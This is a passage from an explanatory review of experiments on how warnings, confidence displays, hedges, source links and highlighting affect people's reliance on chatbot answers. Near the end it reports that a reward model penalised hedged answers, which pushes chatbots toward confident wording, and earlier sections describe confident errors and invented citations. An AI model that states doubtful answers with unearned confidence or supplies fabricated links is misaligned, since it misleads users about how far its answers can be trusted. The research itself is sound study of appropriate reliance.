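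That range covers only false content. Any harm from people rejecting true answers would also multiply at that scale, and *Echoes of Doubt* cites earlier misinformation research in which warnings led people to reject true information. A small effect at low cost is therefore a good argument for a general warning only where people still find correct answers credible, as they did in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues.

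Honesty is a better argument for warnings, because it applies even if they don't change anyone's behaviour. A company that knows its assistant makes mistakes should tell its customers. But such a warning can also increase trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short paragraphs of advice and information, some with disclaimers. Some participants took a disclaimer about AI as a sign that the system was honest or knew its limits, and one said it increased their confidence.

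Those comments are more informative than the study's ratings. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and the average was 3.12 out of 5 for paragraphs with no disclaimer, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for paragraphs that had one. People were evidently not rating the disclaimer's influence alone, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence about whether disclaimers work.

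General warnings might have the most effect on first-time users. Someone who has never seen a chatbot make a mistake may not know that it can, and holds their expectation weakly enough for a warning to change it easily. Bo and colleagues suggest that disclaimers may work best for new users or in short interactions, but they did not test this. In their experiment, how often people used chatbots was unrelated to how they relied on the advice. A statement that chatbots err tells experienced users little they don't already know, which may be another reason why the medical students ignored it.

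Better wording might help both groups. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would be true whether a system erred once in a thousand answers or once in three, so it gives users little idea of how much to trust the average answer. A host that tests its assistant could publish the error rate, or name the subjects on which the assistant does worst. Blanchard and colleagues found no single experiment that compared how closely people scrutinise different kinds of content, such as prices, policies and medical advice. Companies therefore have little evidence about which subjects most need their own warning.

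### Whether warnings wear off

People who use a chatbot every day may see the same warning thousands of times. Researchers expect them to stop noticing it, as people do with repeated computer security warnings. Elangovan et al. and Cabrera et al. both designed their warnings with this risk in mind, but neither team measured how quickly people stopped noticing them.

Todkar attributes the weakness of AI disclaimers partly to this kind of habituation, but the evidence is thin. The average influence rating for paragraphs about AI was 3.11 with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer, a negligible difference on a flawed measure. Each participant also saw only about ten paragraphs, and the study did not vary how often a warning appeared.

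In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants saw the warning with all 18 answers, and it had an effect on average. The average doesn't show whether the effect was steady throughout or strong at first and gone by the end. Either way, results from 18 answers in a quarter of an hour are weak evidence about months of use.

Ignoring a permanent warning can also be reasonable, because the warning appears beside right and wrong answers alike. Once users have a fair idea of the assistant's accuracy, seeing the warning again gives them no reason to revise that idea. Bo and colleagues suggest varying the reminder within the conversation or showing it only when errors are especially likely. The second option might slow habituation and would also turn a general warning into a targeted one.

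## Experiments on confidence displays, citations and highlighting

Confidence displays, source links and highlighting, unlike general warnings, can vary from one answer to the next, so they could help users reject doubtful answers and still accept sound ones. This works only if the signals differ between right and wrong answers.

### When a confidence display helps

Suppose an airline's assistant marks some answers "95% sure" and others "60% sure". A traveller can check any answer by phoning the airline, but only has the patience to check those marked 60%. The table shows the results for 200 questions, with 100 answers at each confidence level.

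| Assistant | Right, of 100 marked 95% | Right, of 100 marked 60% | Errors caught | Errors followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 95 | 60 | 40 | 5 |
| Overconfident | 70 | 55 | 45 | 30 |

Checking 100 randomly chosen answers by phone would catch half of the errors. With the same number of calls, the traveller catches 89% of the errors if the assistant is well calibrated, but 60% if it is overconfident, which is little better than choosing at random. With the overconfident assistant, the traveller also follows 30 wrong answers while expecting to follow five.

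The overconfident assistant has two faults, which researchers measure separately. Its confidence numbers are too high by an average of 15 percentage points, which is its calibration error. They are also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is called discrimination. Researchers usually measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The well-calibrated assistant scores 0.75 and the overconfident one 0.58.

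Poor discrimination is a worse fault than poor calibration. A user who learns that "95%" really means 70% can adjust for it, but no adjustment helps if right and wrong answers get nearly the same confidence scores.

### What models know and what users think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both properties in language models and in the people reading their answers. A model calculates probabilities for the words it might write next, which users normally don't see. The researchers used these probabilities to work out the model's confidence in its answer.

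In the first experiment, 122 people read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, with the models' ordinary explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 for discrimination between right and wrong answers, while the readers' estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Most of the models' information about which answers were doubtful therefore did not reach the readers.

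Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, partly because of which questions the researchers chose. They deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and readers had no way of knowing that.

People also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's answer. The published accuracy figures imply that they followed about 86% of its right answers and 78% of its wrong ones.

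In the second experiment, with 179 people, each answer began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and had a long explanation, a short one or none. People's estimates followed the phrases closely and also rose with the length of the explanation. But long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the phrase.

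Steyvers and colleagues had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of accurate phrases, they reanalyzed only the cases where the phrase happened to match that confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, because nobody in the experiment used a system whose phrases consistently matched its confidence. People might pay more attention to the phrases once they learned that the phrases were informative.

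Even in the matched cases, people did not make more correct decisions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no better answer to replace it. When people rejected the model's answer in the multiple-choice experiments, their own answers were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A confidence display is therefore most useful to someone who can look the answer up, like the traveller with a phone.

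### Hedging in medical search

In *I’m Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 American participants eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most of them also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, which the researchers adapted from answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

One group saw no hedges. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a wrong answer was no more likely to have one than a right answer.

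People who saw no hedges followed 88.5% of the AI's right answers and 67% of its wrong ones, and 63.9% of their final answers were correct. Accuracy was 72.8% among people who saw first-person hedges, a statistically significant improvement, and 67.9% among those who saw impersonal hedges, which was not a significant one. People with no AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, but the AI in this experiment was wrong half the time.

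Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how often they followed the AI. The estimates for individual answers suggest a more complicated pattern.

| Wording of the hedges | Right answers followed, no hedge | Right answers followed, hedge | Wrong answers followed, no hedge | Wrong answers followed, hedge |
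|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92% | 89% | 56% | 48% |
| Impersonal | 95% | 83% | 67% | 52% |

Impersonal hedges had a larger effect than first-person hedges on how people treated the answers that contained them. But people in the first-person group were also more careful with wrong answers that had no hedge. They followed 56% of these, compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. First-person hedges may have made people warier of the system as a whole. In line with this, 20.7% of people in that group attributed the uncertainty to the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, who more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information.

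The hedges were random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. Sensitivity, the signal detection measure of how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.3 with or without a first-person hedge, and it fell from about 1.2 to 0.9 with an impersonal one. The hedges mostly made people more willing to reject an answer, which helped because half of the answers were wrong.

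If the same effects held elsewhere, a first-person hedge would improve decisions on yes-or-no questions only where the hedged answers were right less than about 74% of the time, and an impersonal hedge only where they were right less than about 57% of the time. If an assistant that is right 90% of the time put an impersonal hedge on every answer, then for every 100 answers its users would reject ten or eleven more right ones and one or two more wrong ones than they would without hedges. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis, but they show why a host should hedge only the answers that are likely to be wrong.

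### Confident errors

In 2023, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families on multiple-choice questions for *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). When the prompt did not ask about certainty, only 5% of the answers expressed any confidence or doubt. Across all of the prompts, answers that sounded certain were right more often than those that sounded doubtful (53% against 32%), but they were still wrong almost half the time.

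Those models are now obsolete, and current ones may hedge quite differently. The 2025 paper *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* compares how well several models hedge, using phrases that people had annotated. Readers' interpretations of such phrases probably change more slowly than the models do.

Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about the capitals of little-known countries, along with only the opening words of an AI's answer. People chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it about 90% of the time if it began with something like "I'm certain it's", and about 10% of the time if it began with a hedge. They relied on plain statements such as "The answer is" about as often as on the confident ones, so a chatbot that never expresses doubt seems certain of everything it says.

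Three more groups of 25 then played 50 rounds with complete answers and feedback. Following a right answer earned a point, following a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up earned nothing. Half the answers were wrong. When confident wording always went with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, people made the correct choice 97% of the time.

In another group, five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds were worded confidently. People followed these answers 73% of the time and, judging from the published figures, followed confidently worded right answers about 85% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, because only two thirds of the confident answers in those rounds were right. But following all of them was still the best strategy under the scoring rules, earning an average of a third of a point per answer.

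Even after the wording became reliable again, this group made the correct choice only 86% of the time. People in this group also followed hedged answers a little more often than those who had seen only the opening words, although the hedged answers in their game were always wrong. The third group, which had seen five right answers with hedges, recovered completely, to 98%. The groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, so ordinary users might learn more slowly.

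In the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues, several confident errors lowered people's bets for the rest of the session. Another group saw five right answers marked with low confidence. Afterwards, this group earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for people who had seen five confident errors and 5.2 for people who had seen neither. In this game, showing too little confidence did almost as much harm as showing too much, and people did not recover as they had with Zhou's hedges.

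The display's design helps explain why the confident errors were so disruptive. On ordinary questions, right answers were marked with a confidence between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones between 20% and 55%, so any answer marked above 55% was right. A player who accepted every answer marked 45% or higher and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of answers correctly, and players who saw no misleading answers did about that well. The confident errors were marked 70% to 100%, where players had learned to trust the answers.

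The same results show that people can use a confidence display that is badly calibrated but separates right answers from wrong ones well. Before the errors began, answers marked 60% were always right, so 60% was far too low as a probability. Players learned what the number meant because they saw the correct answer after every bet, feedback that few chatbot users get.

### Links and explanations

Users who get no such feedback have to check answers themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether links and explanations help them do so. Their 308 American participants answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI called "Theta" gave the right answer to half of the questions. Its answers came with an explanation written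 by ChatGPT, three links found by the AI search engine Perplexity, both or neither.

The table shows how often people's final answer matched Theta's, and the resulting sensitivity.

| Added to the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |

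Sensitivity started below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations led people to follow more answers, both right and wrong. Links led them to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is the pattern of calibrated distrust, although sensitivity was still very low.

Explanations and links work differently because an explanation comes from the same system as the answer and supports it whether the answer is right or wrong. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct or why the wrong answer was correct. Without links, people rated the justification for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. People who don't know the subject can judge whether an explanation sounds good, but they often can't tell whether it is true.

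Explanations also discouraged further questions. When a wrong answer had neither an explanation nor links, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time. With an explanation, that fell to 28%.

An explanation can expose an error if it contradicts itself. One of Theta's answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so the difference may be partly due to the particular questions.

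People opened at least one link in 26% of the cases that included links, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Most answers were therefore wrong even after someone opened a link, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. People chose whether to open links, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway.

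On these figures, links alone lead to more correct decisions than explanations alone if the assistant is right less than about 75% of the time. Above that, explanations do better, but only because people follow more of the answers. At 90% accuracy, people would be right 69% of the time with links, 72% with explanations and 74% with both. They would be right 90% of the time if they followed every answer, so with an assistant that accurate, underreliance would be a bigger problem than overreliance.

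### When a citation adds unearned trust

Links made people more confident even when Theta was wrong. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although most had not opened a link. One participant in the medical study by Kim and colleagues wrote that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

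The mere presence of a link is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers have links more often than wrong ones. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and adds links to 90% of its right answers but only 30% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, an answer with a link is then 92% likely to be right. If the assistant instead adds links to 90% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, an answer with a link is 80% likely to be right. A user who assumes the first pattern when the second is true overestimates the chance that a linked answer is right by 12 percentage points.

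The results for Theta are close to a best case, because its links were good. Journalists in the broadcasters' audit found links that were invented and links to pages that did not contain the claim. Such links could reassure the many people who never click them and waste the time of people who do. Biswas and Lin cite earlier research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. They found web addresses in only about 1% of real answers.

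Linking to the exact article, or better still to the relevant passage, could also protect the named source, because it would make it easier for readers to see whether the newspaper or the assistant made the mistake.

### Highlighting doubtful parts

A single confidence score for a whole answer does not show which part is doubtful. If only the fuel consumption figure in an assistant's description of a car is uncertain, highlighting it would let the reader check that figure instead of the whole description.

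Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested highlighting in *Effects of LLM-Based Search on Decision Making*. People chose cars using either ordinary web search or AI search, which sometimes gave wrong information. Kim and colleagues cite the results in their medical study as part of the evidence that showing uncertainty can encourage appropriate reliance, particularly when the system's estimates are well calibrated.

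An experiment by Bo and colleagues, which used logic questions and estimates from photographs, was less encouraging. It tested three aids, one of which highlighted words where the model's uncertainty was high. Blanchard and colleagues report that each aid reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but that people generally did not get better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some groups, people felt more confident after a poor decision about whether to rely on the AI.

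The results may be mixed partly because a model's uncertainty about a word differs from uncertainty about a fact. A model might give similar probabilities to "roughly" and "about", so a display based on word probabilities could highlight a harmless choice. The display could also leave a false date unmarked because the model gave it a high probability. Kim and colleagues argue that a more useful measure would estimate how likely a statement is to be correct.

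How much highlighting helps may also depend on the task. A reader can look up a car's fuel consumption, but can't learn the right conclusion from a highlighted word in a chain of reasoning. Readers might also assume that unhighlighted text has been verified, much as they took plain statements for confident ones. Testing this would require counting the errors people miss in the unhighlighted parts of an answer, with and without highlighting elsewhere.

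### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing functions are interface features that make people think for themselves before they accept an AI's suggestion, for instance by asking them to decide first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested them with people making decisions about nutrition, using an AI whose suggestions were sometimes wrong. They found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance but requires extra effort.

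Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can help because the user's own answer works like a confidence display. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The AI's answer is 90% likely to be right when they agree but only 63% likely when they disagree, so the user knows which answers to look up. If the user can only guess, the AI's answer is 80% likely to be right in either case, so deciding first doesn't help.

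Other experiments suggest that having people decide before they see the AI's answer does not solve the problem. Participants in the study by Bo and colleagues did this, but without a warning they still followed more than half of the AI's bad advice on the logic questions. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people also decided first, and when the AI contradicted them they resisted most of its bad advice but also most of its good advice. Deciding first may lead people to defend their answer instead of comparing it with the AI's.

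Understanding the task first may also help. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by C. Liu, Zhou and others, in which 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with an AI whose answers had false information added. People who relied on the AI too much often skipped reading the task properly and copied whole paragraphs, and some accepted false information after hesitating over it. Those who relied on it less read the task carefully. Careful people may be more likely both to read the task closely and to rely less on the AI, so the experiment does not show that making everyone read the task first would reduce overreliance.

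### Effort, annoyance and lost answers

Each of these aids takes up users' time. In the experiment with Theta, people spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question if they opened a link and 1.1 minutes if they did not. In the medical study, people who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Hedges should encourage such searches, but searching uses up some of the time that the AI was supposed to save, and it changes nothing if the hedged answer was right.

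Users may also abandon a system that keeps expressing doubt. People in the first-person group were less willing to use the search engine than those who saw no hedges (2.91 against 3.25 out of 5), although they had answered more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges did not have this effect, but they reduced the use of right answers more than first-person hedges did, from 95% to 83%.

This dislike of hedging can influence how chatbots are built. Developers train them partly on people's ratings, often with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers raters will prefer. Zhou and colleagues tested a publicly available reward model on phrases used to introduce an answer. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In the ratings used to train it, hedges were only slightly more common in texts that people rejected (5.02%) than in those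 they preferred (4.47%), so raters' mild dislike of hedges may have become a strong penalty in the model.

Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to which aids work. In the car-choice experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people found AI search more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions. In the experiment with Theta, people rated the justification for a wrong answer 5.5 out of 7 when it had only an explanation and 3.9 when it had only links, although the links protected them better. A company that chose its display by asking customers what they liked would probably keep the explanations and remove the hedges.
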